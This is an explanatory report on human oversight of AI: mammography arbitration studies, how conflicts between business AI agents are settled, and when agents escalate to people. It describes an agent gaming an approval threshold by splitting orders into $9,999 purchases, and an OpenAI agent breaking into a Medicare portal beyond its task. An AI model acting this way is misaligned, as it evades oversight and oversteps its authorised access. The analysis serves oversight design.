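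This result affects how to read the companion study, in which Kelly and colleagues report that using AI as the second reader increased cancer detection by 17.7%, from 8.7 to 10.2 per 1,000 women, at services that arbitrate all recalls, and by 20.2% at services that arbitrate only disagreements. But they used historical records, so they could count only the cancers that would have gone forward to arbitration or further tests. The gain therefore doesn't reflect the arbiters' decisions, although the 32.1% time saving reported beside it in the summary includes the time those decisions take. When real arbiters decided the cases in Warren and colleagues' study, detection was 7.8 per 1,000 in the AI arm and 7.6 in the human arm, a difference that could be due to chance.

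### Did the arbiters discard good evidence?

In 93 women who had cancer or later developed it, the AI had recommended a recall and the arbiters overruled it. The original screening had found 13 of these cancers. Another 28 were interval cancers, and 52 appeared at the next round. The arbiters may have dismissed valid warnings because they distrusted the AI, or the AI may have given them nothing they could use.

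The first has some support. The location of the cancer was known for 84 of the 93 women. In 24 of these women, the AI had marked only the cancer. In another 20 it had marked the cancer along with other areas, and in four women with more than one cancer it had marked one correctly. So 48 women had at least one accurate mark. The arbiters also didn't have much confidence in the system. Of the 21 who answered a survey afterwards, 15 said they "somewhat trusted" it, the second-lowest of five options.

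However, in the remaining 36 women the AI had not marked the right place. An arbiter who judged the marked area harmless was right about that area, even though the woman had cancer elsewhere or would develop it. These cases count as correct warnings only because the study's main analysis was based on whether the AI flagged the right woman. When Warren and colleagues also required the right location, the AI's own sensitivity fell from 27% to 16% for interval cancers and from 29% to 15% for next-round cancers.

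Even an accurate box may surround tissue that looks normal. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists look back at the screening mammograms of 119 women with interval cancers. The radiologists found no visible abnormality in 68.9% of cases. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists reviewed 46 interval cancers using a more detailed type of mammogram and classified 41% as having shown no sign of cancer at screening. An arbiter has less information than these radiologists did, because the arbiter doesn't know that a cancer will later be diagnosed.

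The arbiters also had evidence that the AI lacked, because the AI doesn't analyse earlier mammograms. About three-quarters of the 93 women had one, compared with about half of all the women arbitrated in the AI arm. If a marked area looks the same as it did three years before, an arbiter has a sensible reason to dismiss it, though that decision will sometimes be wrong for a slow-growing cancer.

Warren and colleagues' figures allow a more direct test of whether the images contained much usable evidence of later cancers. The AI flagged about 105 of the women with interval or next-round cancers, and the arbiters overruled 80 of those flags, upholding about a quarter. The AI also sent 3,124 flags on healthy women to arbitration, and the arbiters upheld 26% of them. They were no more likely to uphold a warning about a future cancer than a false alarm. If the images had contained much usable evidence,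 the arbiters should have upheld a larger share of the true warnings. They did far better with cancers that the original screening had found, overruling the AI in only 13 of more than 300 cases.

A lack of usable evidence therefore seems the better explanation for most of the 93 women. The 24 with a single accurate box are the most likely exceptions, although nobody has established how many of their cancers were visible.

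Accepting more of the AI's recommendations would have led to many more unnecessary recalls. Besides the 93 mistaken overrulings, the arbiters correctly overruled the AI for 2,307 healthy women. Upholding the AI's flags in all of these cases would have meant about 25 unnecessary recalls for each additional woman with cancer, compared with about four for each cancer found in the AI arm as it was run.

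The flags were still informative. Excluding cancers found at the original screening, about 3% of the women the AI flagged developed cancer during the follow-up, compared with about 0.6% of those it didn't flag. The arbiters could only recall a woman or send her home until her next screening in three years. A 3% risk may be too low to justify an immediate recall, but it could justify an earlier appointment or a different kind of scan, which Warren and colleagues suggest exploring.

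### When readers don't know the source

Warren and colleagues' arbiters always knew which opinion came from the AI. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) tested whether this knowledge matters. Either an AI system or one of five radiologists read each mammogram first. One of four other radiologists then saw the first reader's marks and made the final decision, with no separate arbitration. The researchers randomly varied whether the second reader knew the source of the marks. When the source was hidden, marks from the AI and the radiologists looked the same.

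Second readers corrected 19.1% of the first reader's errors when they knew whether that reader was an AI or a person, and 13.6% when they didn't. They were also better at correcting the AI's mistakes than similar mistakes by people, mainly because they removed its false alarms. Final accuracy was still lower when the AI read first (80.8%) than when a person did (85.0%), because the AI had raised more false alarms.

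Second readers also dismissed 13 correct marks, all made by the AI. They knew the source in seven of these cases but not in the other six, so prejudice against AI can't easily explain those six. The marks may have been less convincing because most of these cancers were small or subtle, and false alarms elsewhere in the same images may have distracted the readers. Still, 13 cases are too few to rule out a bias. The readers also had no earlier mammograms, and 95 of the 220 women in the sample had cancer, a far higher share than in ordinary screening. Sossavi and colleagues also cite evidence from ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial, that radiologists gave less weight in their discussions to the AI's flags than to a colleague's.

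### A second look at cases only the AI flagged

The GEMINI study in Aberdeen kept both human readers and used AI to look for cancers they had missed. It covered 10,889 women screened in 2023 (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*). Two people read each mammogram without seeing the AI's output, and a third settled any disagreement. If they decided against recall but the AI had flagged the case, two or three senior readers reviewed it with the AI's marks visible, and their decisions affected the women's care.

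The AI flagged 1,345 women whom the normal process had cleared. The senior readers recalled 55 of them, and 11 had cancer. Ordinary arbitration had cleared four of those 11. Double reading had found 106 cancers, so the extra review increased detection by about 10%, or one more cancer per 1,000 women.

The senior readers thus acted on some of the AI's warnings, with better results than the arbiters in London. Their position differed in that the AI was added to two human readers, so it didn't have to make up for losing one. They were also told to recall women with subtle changes that might point to cancer, as well as those with clearly suspicious findings, which is a lower threshold for recall than many arbiters would apply on their own.

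The readers most often dismissed a flag because the area had not changed since the previous mammogram (53.6% of cases) or because it looked benign (30.2%). They spent 30 seconds or less on 63% of the reviews, which de Vries and colleagues take as a sign that experienced readers can quickly reject a poor recommendation. That may be right, but three years of follow-up are not yet available, so nobody knows how many of the 1,290 women they didn't recall will develop an interval cancer. The London study could count this kind of mistake because the outcomes were already known.

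The extra review adds about 6% to the number of human readings. To offset this, de Vries and colleagues simulated a workflow in which the AI also replaces the second reader whenever it and the first reader agree that no recall is needed. This would cut the workload by 31% if one person did each extra review, 25% with two and 19% with three. The actual reviews used two or three. The simulation can't show whether first readers would become less careful if they knew no colleague would check most of their decisions.

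A stricter threshold for the extra review would have sent a third fewer cases (896) to the senior readers but missed one of the 11 cancers. A screening service could reasonably prefer either threshold, depending on how many senior readers it has.

### Why MASAI answers a different question

The strongest evidence that AI can improve screening comes from MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 with standard double reading. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, screening with AI also detected 29% more cancers and required 44% less reading by radiologists.

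Lund University reports 12% fewer interval cancers with AI support, 82 compared with 93, but the statistical uncertainty runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. MASAI was designed to show that AI support was no more than 20% worse on this measure, and it did. The improvement in sensitivity is less likely to be due to chance. The sensitivity figures can't be compared directly with the 49.2% in London, because MASAI followed women for two years and did not count cancers found at the next screening round as missed.

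MASAI also used the AI differently, to give each mammogram a score from 1 to 10 that determined how many radiologists would read it. One radiologist read mammograms with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. For scores of 8 and above, the radiologists could see the areas the AI had marked. The AI did not count as one of the readers, so a disagreement between it and a radiologist did not automatically go to arbitration. A radiologist who disagreed with a mark could disregard it.

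The trial therefore compares two whole ways of organising screening. It can't separate the effect of the marks from the effect of having two people read the riskiest cases, and it doesn't show how often radiologists were right to disregard the AI. A hospital that wants to replace its second reader with AI can't assume it will get MASAI's results, even if it buys the same software.

MASAI included one rule about whose judgment prevails. The 1% of women with the highest AI scores were to be recalled unless a radiologist identified an obvious false alarm. In London, the AI's recommendation had no such priority, and a woman was recalled only if a pair of arbiters decided she should be. Nobody has yet compared the two defaults on the same cases, which would show how many of the lost warnings a different rule could save and how many healthy women it would recall.

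## How disagreements between AI systems are settled

The people who read mammograms may disagree about an image, but they all want to find cancers without recalling healthy women. AI systems that share a workflow don't always have a common aim. Singapore's IMDA gives the example of a support agent that offers refunds to resolve complaints quickly, while a revenue agent blocks refunds above a limit. Its framework has no rule on which agent should prevail.

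Suppose a shop uses a support agent and a revenue agent, and a customer complains that a €300 coffee machine arrived five days late. The support agent offers €80 back, but the revenue agent blocks any refund over €50.

### Facts and goals

The agents may disagree because they have different information. If the revenue agent's records show that the parcel arrived on time, someone can check the courier's tracking data, which should end the disagreement.

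Two of a shop's AI agents may agree that a parcel is late and still produce different answers, because one department set up its agent to close complaints and another set up its own to limit losses. Tracking data can't show how much the shop should spend to keep a customer happy, so someone with authority over both departments has to decide.

*Agentic Workflows for Resolving Conflict Over Shared Resources* (2026) lists the usual causes of conflict between agents as misaligned goals, competition for resources, partial information, fragmented authority and bad timing. Of these, only partial information is clearly solvable with more evidence.

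The Gradient Institute's *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) gives a hypothetical example of what can happen when nobody decides which agent's goal takes priority. A retailer's inventory agent has to keep products in stock, and its cash-flow agent has to limit the money tied up in them. When the inventory agent orders more, the cash-flow agent delays the orders, so the inventory agent marks every order as critical. The cash-flow agent then requires the finance chief's approval for orders above $10,000, and the inventory agent splits its orders into purchases of $9,999. Both agents meet their targets, but the retailer loses its bulk discounts and still runs out of stock.

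Agents can also break a company's rules without any visible dispute. In *EAIR*, Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026) simulated a company where five service agents could each compensate a customer up to an individual limit, with a separate cap on the customer's total. The total exceeded the cap in 47 of 60 runs, including a third of the runs with the best models. Each payment could be within the paying agent's limit, so no agent had a reason to object. After other agents diagnosed the fault and changed the workflow's controls, the total stayed under the cap in all 20 new runs. The retest used only one model and the company was simulated, but the study suggests that a shared limit needs a check on the total.

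### Five ways to settle a disagreement

| Method | Who sets the rule | Who can see that the agents disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed precedence | Whoever configures the workflow, ideally on the instructions of a manager over both departments | Nobody, unless the software records blocked actions |
| Coordinating agent | Whoever writes its instructions | Staff who read its logs |
| Majority vote | Whoever picks the systems and the number of votes needed | Anyone with access to the separate votes, but not someone who gets only the result |
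| Judge model | Whoever picks the model and writes its criteria | Staff who can read the competing answers as well as the verdict |
| Referral to a person | Managers who set the escalation procedure | The person who receives the case |

Fixed precedence suits conflicts between goals, because a manager can set the priority once for every case. If the revenue limit takes precedence, the customer gets at most €50. But the rule applies even where it makes no sense. If the shop overcharged a customer by €55, the customer should get all of it back, but the limit would block the full refund.

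*S5-SHB Agent* (2026), a research design for smart homes, gives precedence only to the safety agent, whose commands always override conflicting ones. A language model resolves other conflicts, and if that fails, the software scores the agents on past performance. It also logs every conflict and why one command won, so the homeowner could later learn of the dispute.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) advises developers to write explicit priority rules or appoint an agent to arbitrate, and warns that leaving conflict resolution implicit will lead to contradictory outputs or endless loops. Speed may also decide which request succeeds. If the shop's payment software carries out requests as they arrive, the €80 could go out before the revenue agent has checked it. *Auditing Action Settlement in LLM Agent Environments* (2026) explains that letting agents act simultaneously doesn't determine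 whose action takes effect. Rejecting all conflicting requests removes the advantage of being first but may also block useful work.

A coordinating agent can consider more of the circumstances than a fixed rule can. It divides up a task, calls on specialised agents and combines their results. The Gradient Institute warns that the specialised agents generally can't see the whole task, so the coordinator's mistakes affect everything below it. For example, it may ask the wrong agent. In another of Ma and colleagues' simulations, the workflow sent a contract review away from the only reviewer with the relevant policy documents in 149 of 240 runs. In those runs, a disagreement that might have exposed the contract's defect had little chance to arise.

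A coordinating agent also has no authority to weigh customer satisfaction against revenue. If its instructions don't cover this, its answer becomes shop policy that no manager chose. *ArgRE* (Cheng, 2026) observes that systems of this kind typically resolve conflicts by rough heuristics, and proposes formal argumentation, a method for working out which arguments survive the objections to them. This makes the reasoning easier to check. But if two arguments defeat each other, as the case for more refunds and the case for fewer might, the strictest version of the method accepts neither, and a person still has to choose.

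### The arithmetic of a majority vote

Voting makes sense for questions of fact, such as whether photographs of the coffee machine show transport damage, but it is a poor way to settle conflicts between goals. If the shop added a second revenue agent, the two would outvote the support agent on every large refund, so the outcome would depend on how many agents each department had.

Suppose three systems answer a yes-or-no question, each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. All three are right in 51.2% of cases (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), and exactly two are right in 38.4% (3 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2), so the majority is right 89.6% of the time.

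Suppose three systems each err in 20% of cases and the majority decides. If they always err on the same cases, the majority is right only 80% of the time, and the two extra systems add nothing. Voting can even be less accurate than using one system. If exactly two systems were wrong whenever any erred, the majority would be wrong in 30% of cases, because the three error rates add up to 60% and each wrong majority takes two errors.

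| How the errors fall | Majority is right | Systems disagree | Unanimous answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 89.6% | 48% of cases | 98.5% |
| On all three systems at once | 80% | Never | 80% |
| Always on two systems at once | 70% | 30% of cases | 100% |

If three AI systems are each right 80% of the time but nearly always agree, their agreement is a sign that they share their mistakes. Independent systems with that accuracy would disagree on almost half of all cases.

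### How far language models share errors

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared somewhat more errors, but so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. Buying models from several vendors therefore gives less protection against shared errors than it might seem to.

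This measure is less useful for yes-or-no questions, because two systems that are both wrong must give the same answer. The relevant figure there is how often both are wrong on the same case. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tests voting more directly. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5% and at least one model was right on 98.4%. Weak models can pull a vote's accuracy below that of the best model even when errors are independent. But a majority vote of 15 independent systems, each right only 75% of the time, would be right about 98% of the time, so shared errors probably explain most of the shortfall. When models were wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

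Asking models how sure they are may not reveal errors they share. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports a comparison of four models from two companies on 46 hard science questions. All four got the same six questions wrong, and their confidence was high on the wrong answers they shared. The sample is too small to show how common this is.

These are all exam questions with known answers. It is not known whether models share errors to the same extent when they assess damaged goods or insurance claims. To find out, a company would have to test its own systems on past cases, as the insurer could with its adjusters and its model.

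### A model as judge

A company can have another model compare the competing answers instead of counting votes. Cyber Sierra, a Singapore company in one of IMDA's case studies, uses a judge model to check an agent's answers to security questionnaires. The judge assesses whether each answer addresses the question and whether the retrieved documents support it, and the software runs separate numerical checks. If the agent can't pass both within three attempts, the software stops it.

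Judging is harder when there is less outside evidence to check against, and judges tend to prefer answers from their own model. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors, then had each model rank all eight answers without being told who wrote them. To separate favouritism from quality, the researchers compared each answer's rank from its own model with its average rank from the other seven. All eight models favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. The preference was smaller, at 0.53 to 0.62 places, when the models judged simulated consultations. Labelling the answers with their authors reduced the preference only slightly. The study compares judges with one another, so it doesn't show how often favouritism led to a medically worse choice.

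The bias extends to related models. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, tested four families of older open models, with no judge assessing its own answers. Answers received 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from judges of their own family than from other judges. Familiarity may be part of the reason, since judges predicted text from their own family more easily, and adjusting for predictability reduced the measured effect by 61%.

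The judges also picked a different winner in 55.4% of comparisons when Awuni and colleagues swapped the order of the answers. A shop could ask its judge twice, reversing the order the second time, and send the case to a person if the verdict changed. With judges like these, however, it would refer more than half of all disputes.

Detailed scoring criteria don't reliably remove the bias. Ansari and colleagues found the bias both with and without such criteria, and *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that it was stronger when a judge recognised an answer as its own. But *CAREBench* (2026), which tests models on child safety, found no strong sign that judges were more lenient towards models from their own family. The size of the bias seems to depend on the task.

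Judges also have trouble marking answers better than their own. Kim and colleagues simulated judges that marked other models' answers by comparing them with their own. Each judge overrated most of the less accurate models, because it marked shared mistakes as correct, and underrated more accurate ones. If the shop's judge runs on the same model as the support agent, it may therefore favour the refund for reasons unrelated to the customer's case. A judge from another model family would reduce that risk, but the shop should still compare its verdicts with those of experienced staff.

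### Referral to a person

A manager over both departments can settle the coffee-machine dispute, whether it concerns the delivery date or the shop's priorities, but this is difficult when there are many disputes. Suppose the home insurer ran three independent systems, each 80% accurate, on its 400 daily claims and referred every split vote to its adjusters. They would receive 192 claims a day, which at twelve minutes each would take about 38 of their 80 working hours. If the systems shared all their errors, they would never disagree and no claims would be referred, but 80 a day would be decided wrongly.

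Repeated referrals about the same conflict of goals usually mean a rule is missing. If the manager approves €80 for late deliveries every time, the shop should raise the limit for them instead of asking again.

There is little field evidence on any of the five methods. The measurements come from exams, rankings of written answers and simulations. IMDA's case studies describe systems in real use, but they don't report how often agents disagreed, which side prevailed or whether it was right. No workplace data yet shows that a judge model settles disputes better than a fixed rule, or that either does better than a manager.

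### When the agents belong to different organisations

Suppose the customer also has an agent, which demands a full refund from the shop's agent. No manager has authority over both agents. Each side may keep its goals and limits private, in which case a method that depends on knowing both agents' goals won't work. IMDA adds that outcomes are harder to test for and anticipate when an organisation can't inspect the other side's system.

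Technical standards define how AI agents communicate. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A) lets agents built by different developers find one another and exchange work. Shahid and colleagues point out that neither defines how a person approves, overrides or escalates the agents' work. They are promoting their own protocol, CHAP, but they are right about this gap. CHAP can record a disagreement about work in another company's system, but the two companies would first have to agree on who decides.

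Contracts can help settle disagreements between AI systems run by different parties. IMDA advises organisations to make each party's obligations clear, particularly on security, performance guarantees and data protection. These terms set out what a supplier owes, but not necessarily whose agent prevails in a dispute over a single transaction. The drug company MSD avoids many of these disputes by confining vendors' agents to their own platforms by default, although this means losing some useful work across platforms.

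Without an agreed rule, whoever controls the action has the advantage. The shop holds the money, so if the agents can't agree, the customer gets no more than the shop's agent will offer unless a person or a court steps in. There seem to be no figures on how often agents of different companies deadlock in this way.

The shop's terms of sale could deal in advance with disagreements about both the facts and the amount of compensation. They could make the courier's tracking record decisive on when the parcel arrived and fix the compensation for each day of delay. They would also need to name someone at the shop whom the customer can contact when the tracking record is wrong.

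## When and how a system escalates to a person

The shop's customer has to find someone who can correct the tracking record, but when an AI system escalates a case, its software has to reach the right person, preferably before a wrong decision takes effect. This takes more than an alert, because reviewers have limited time and sometimes don't answer.

### One escalation from start to finish

Suppose the home insurer now uses an agent, and the agent has drafted a letter refusing the burst-pipe claim. The escalation could run like this:

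1. The software recognises the letter as a refusal, which the insurer's rules don't allow the agent to send alone. This is the trigger.
2. The software holds the letter and anything that depends on it, such as closing the file.
3. It sends a message that states the proposed refusal, the €6,000 at stake, the staining in the photographs and the plumber's report that contradicts it.
4. The message goes to an adjuster, since the sum is within an adjuster's limit.
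5. The adjuster has until the end of the next working day to respond.
6. The adjuster approves the refusal, pays the claim or passes it to the supervisor, and records a reason. The agent then carries out the decision.
7. If the deadline passes without an answer, the letter stays on hold and the case moves to a second adjuster.

IMDA recommends short, clear escalation requests that include the risk of the action or a confidence score, because reviewers struggle with long logs and raw data. But a short request can leave out a crucial document, so it should probably always include the best evidence against what the agent proposes. For high-risk actions, IMDA suggests that reviewers give a written justification before they approve or reject. Asking for reasons in both cases is sensible, since a reviewer who has to explain only rejections will find it easier to approve.

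IMDA also advises organisations to deny an action by default when the approval process fails, for example when no supervisor is reachable or the agent attempts something that no approval policy covers. At the claims desk, this default blocks the refusal letter but doesn't deny the claim. If an adjuster is off sick, the customer waits longer, but the absence doesn't cost them the €6,000.

Denying requests by default is safe only if waiting is safe. If the agent asks for permission to send an emergency plumber while water is running into the kitchen, blocking that action overnight could ruin the rest of the house. The insurer should choose a fallback for such cases in advance, perhaps letting the agent spend up to €300 on stopping a leak. Aurora's driverless trucks have a similar fallback and pull off the road when no remote worker answers.

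### How likely an error has to be

Human review costs money, so an organisation needs a way to decide which cases justify it. Suppose a company uses a model to approve or block card payments. A wrong decision costs $500, a review costs $5, and the reviewer catches 60% of the model's errors.

Let *p* be the probability that the model is wrong about a payment, *L* the loss from an error, *r* the reviewer's chance of catching it and *c* the cost of the review. Without a review, the expected loss is *pL*. With one, the company pays *c* and still loses *L* whenever the model errs and the reviewer misses it, so the expected cost is *c* + *p*(1 − *r*)*L*. The review is worthwhile if it makes the total smaller:

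*p* × *r* × *L* > *c*, or equivalently *p* > *c* / (*r* × *L*)

Here the threshold is 5 / (0.6 × 500), or about 1.7%. The company should escalate any payment that the model has more than a 1.7% chance of getting wrong. If reviewers catch only 20% of errors, the threshold rises to 5%, because each review prevents less harm. A company with poor reviewing would therefore do better to improve the reviews or the model than to send reviewers more cases.

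The threshold also depends on the stakes. With the 60% catch rate, it is about 17% for a $50 loss and 0.17% for a $5,000 loss. A single confidence threshold for every case makes sense only if the cases have similar stakes.

The calculation so far assumes that reviewers never overturn correct decisions, but in practice they sometimes do. If they overturned 1% of the correct decisions they reviewed, and each such mistake also cost $500, the threshold would almost double to 3.3%. (The general formula is (*c* + *wM*) / (*rL* + *wM*), where *w* is the chance that the reviewer overturns a correct decision and *M* is the resulting loss.) Catch rates vary widely, so a company that guesses the rate for its own reviewers could set the threshold several times too high or too low.

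### From Chow's rule to learning to defer

The basic rule is much older than current AI. C. K. Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) considers a machine that classifies patterns, such as printed characters, and may reject a case rather than classify it. If a rejection is a fraction *t* as bad as an error, the machine should reject every case where the probability that its best answer is wrong exceeds *t*. Chow proved that no other rule achieves a lower error rate for the same share of rejections if the machine's probabilities are correct.

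At the payment company, *t* would be 5/500, or 1%, which is the threshold for a reviewer who catches every error. The 1.7% threshold is Chow's rule adjusted for reviewers who miss some errors.

Chow's rule treats all rejected cases alike, but a reviewer may be excellent at some and poor at others. Suppose the insurer's model is 80% sure about each of two claims. Adjusters are right 95% of the time on claims like the first, which includes a plumber's report, but only 60% of the time on claims like the second, which has only a blurred photograph. A rule based only on the model's confidence would send both claims to an adjuster or neither, when it would be better to send only the first.

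In learning to defer, a model learns from people's past decisions when to hand a case to a person. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel introduced the approach in *Predict Responsibly* (2018). In their experiments with simulated decision-makers, some of them biased, taking the person's strengths into account could make the combined decisions more accurate and fairer. Mozannar and Sontag's *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) showed how to train the classifier and the deferral rule together. If all errors are equally serious and consulting the expert carries no penalty, the best rule is to defer whenever the expert is more likely than the model to be right about the case. Their training method approaches this rule given enough data and a flexible enough model.

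More recent work studies more realistic settings. Nguyen, Do and Carneiro's *Probabilistic Learning to Defer* (2025) handles experts who have labelled only some of the training cases, and lets the organisation control how much work each expert receives. *Why Ask One When You Can Ask k?* (2025), by Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, extends deferral to several experts at once, and the number consulted depends on the difficulty of the case and the cost of each consultation.

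Methods for agents are less precise. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, a survey by Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), divides an agent's work into perceiving, planning, acting, reflecting and learning. It suggests asking a person for confirmation when confidence drops, but places this check in the reflecting stage, after the agent has acted. That works for a draft the agent can still revise, but for a payment or a refusal letter the check has to come at the planning stage.

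All these methods also depend on past behaviour predicting future behaviour. A deferral rule trained on last year's claims adjusters may work poorly for this year's, particularly if last year's adjusters assessed claims without seeing the model's recommendation.

### When the model's confidence is wrong

The threshold formula needs the true probability of an error, but the company has only the model's estimate. A model is well calibrated if its estimates match its actual error rates, so that it is wrong about 1% of the time when it estimates a 1% chance of error.

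Suppose the model reports a 1% chance of error for each of 1,000 payments but is wrong about 100 of them. All 1,000 fall below the 1.7% threshold, so nobody reviews them. Each review would have cost $5 and prevented $30 of expected loss, so the company loses $25,000 by trusting the estimate. If the model instead reports 5% when the true rate is 0.5%, each review costs $5 but prevents only $1.50 of expected loss, and the queue fills with payments that didn't need review.

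An escalation rule can also fail when the model's error estimates are correct only on average. For example, if 900 payments by existing customers have a 0.5% error rate and 100 by new customers have a 10.5% error rate, the combined rate is 1.5%. A model that reports a 1.5% risk for every payment is right on average, but with any escalation threshold above 1.5%, no payments are escalated, even though the new customers' payments contain 70% of the errors.

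The company can't find the model's confident errors by reviewing escalated cases, because those are the cases where the model's confidence was low. It also needs people to check a random sample of the other cases. Asking several models instead of one doesn't reliably help, since language models can be highly confident in the same wrong answer.

### When reviewers run out of time

Suppose the payment company handles 10,000 cases a day and escalates 8% of them. It has five reviewers, who can each handle 100 cases a day. They receive 800 cases and review 500, which leaves 300 unreviewed every day. After a five-day week the backlog is 1,500 cases, or three days of work for the team.

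If the company lets those 300 go through on the model's decision, its customers lose the protection promised in its policy. If it holds them, honest customers wait longer and longer for their payments. Either way, the number of errors caught depends on which 500 cases the reviewers see. Suppose 500 of the escalated cases each have a 10% chance of error and the other 300 each have a 3% chance. Reviewers who take the riskiest cases first will catch 30 errors a day, while those who take cases in order of arrival will catch about 22. At $500 per error, reviewing the riskiest cases first saves roughly $4,000 a day and costs almost nothing.

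The team could also hurry and review all 800 cases. These contain 59 errors, so the reviewers would have to catch more than 51% of them to beat the 30 they catch by working carefully on the riskiest cases. Hiring three more reviewers is better here, because reviewing the remaining 300 cases would cost $1,500 and prevent about $2,700 of losses.

The company should raise its threshold to between 3% and 10% until it hires more reviewers. The formula prices a review at $5, which is too low when each review displaces a more valuable one. A company that sets its threshold from wages alone will keep producing a backlog, however good its model is.

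### Which actions an agent should ask about

An agent can take dozens of actions on a single case, and it would be hard to estimate an error probability for each. IMDA instead recommends requiring approval for certain kinds of action:

- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data, making a final medical or legal decision, or doing something that may create liability;
- irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending messages or making payments;
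- atypical behaviour, such as opening a database outside the agent's work or choosing a delivery route twice the usual length;
- anything the user has specified, such as purchases above a certain amount.

These triggers are rough substitutes for the formula, and none of them requires a reliable confidence score. High stakes and irreversibility suggest a large loss, atypical behaviour suggests a higher chance of error, and users can adjust for their own risk tolerance. But the categories are broad. If every outgoing message needed approval, the insurer's adjusters would spend much of their day approving letters that confirm receipt of a claim.

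X0PA, another of IMDA's case studies, puts the checkpoints in its recruitment software at shortlisting and final selection, so people make the decisions that matter most to candidates. It also trains recruiters to notice cases where its agents tend to fail, such as unusual career paths.

CodeBuddy, a coding agent that the Chinese technology company Tencent built and its own engineers use, has more detailed permissions. By default:

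| Action | Approval |
|---|---|
| Reading files and listing folders | None |
| Changing files | Required, and valid only for that session |
| Running system commands | Required, then permanent for that project or command |
| Requesting something over the network | Required |
| Using outside tools | Rules allow, ask or deny, with a trust check when someone connects a new server |

Users and organisations can relax these settings for a prototype or tighten them for a project with access to live systems. CodeBuddy explains complex commands and their side effects in plain language before asking for approval. If a command looks suspicious, it asks again even if the user has already approved that type of command.

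It seems odd that permission to change files expires while permission to run a system command can be permanent, since a command can do far more damage. Tencent relies on the check for suspicious commands to make up for this, so a harmful command that looks routine could still run. The plain-language explanations help, but an engineer who doesn't understand a command can't tell whether its explanation is right. IMDA doesn't report how often either safeguard fails.

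To check whether approval still works, IMDA suggests measuring how often reviewers override the agent and how quickly they respond. A low override rate can mean that reviewers are rubber-stamping decisions or, as at the claims desk, that the model is accurate. At the payment company, reviewers who took the riskiest 500 cases and caught 60% of the errors would override the model in only 6% of those cases. Interpreting the rate therefore requires an estimate of how many errors there were to find.

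### How people and agents interrupt the work

Anthropic's study of agent autonomy found that on the most complex tasks, Claude Code paused to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it. The study also found that experienced users interrupt Claude Code more often than beginners do.

These pauses are only partly a safety check. In Anthropic's classification, the agent most often paused to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%), and only 11% of pauses were requests for approval before an action. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). Much of this escalation therefore settles what the user wants, and would be needed even if the agent were perfectly accurate.

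Anthropic argues that requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer, and that it matters more whether people can monitor an agent and step in. The company sells such agents and benefits from fewer restrictions, but a simple calculation supports its argument for routine steps. A ten-second review by an employee who earns $36 an hour costs 10 cents. If the action has a 1% chance of causing a $1 loss and the employee catches 60% of errors, the review prevents an average of 0.6 cents of loss. Requiring approval only for higher-impact or uncertain actions leaves people more time to review them.

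The weak point of escalating by impact is that somebody has to recognise the high-impact actions in advance, and some of them, such as classifying damage to a kitchen floor as "gradual", look minor. An agent that decides when to ask must also detect its own uncertainty, so it can fail in the same way as a badly calibrated model. Anthropic's figures show how often Claude Code stopped, but not how often it should have stopped and didn't.

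### An agent on the Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Its task was to research medical spending. It first tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and failed. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it turned to the portal, which Services Australia runs, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

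OpenAI told the agency by email that the model had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. The company found no evidence that the model had reached patient records. OpenAI said its models were trying to look up answers and "took actions we did not intend" (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026).

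Escalation failed or came late at almost every step. IMDA recommends an automatic alert for events like the failed attempt on the first institute. A pause at that point might have kept the agent off the portal, but nobody intervened. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, up to 54 days after it happened, following a review of billions of past agent runs. The company then took at least another 29 days to tell the Australian government.

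When OpenAI reported the vulnerability on 10 September, it emailed an inbox where members of the public report security problems. Services Australia's staff first saw the email almost 36 hours later, in a daily check of that inbox, and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The news reached the Prime Minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator nine days after the email was sent. The message was reasonably useful, since OpenAI had offered a briefing and supporting evidence. But nobody was monitoring the inbox for urgent warnings, and the agency had no fast way to pass them from there to the people who needed to know.

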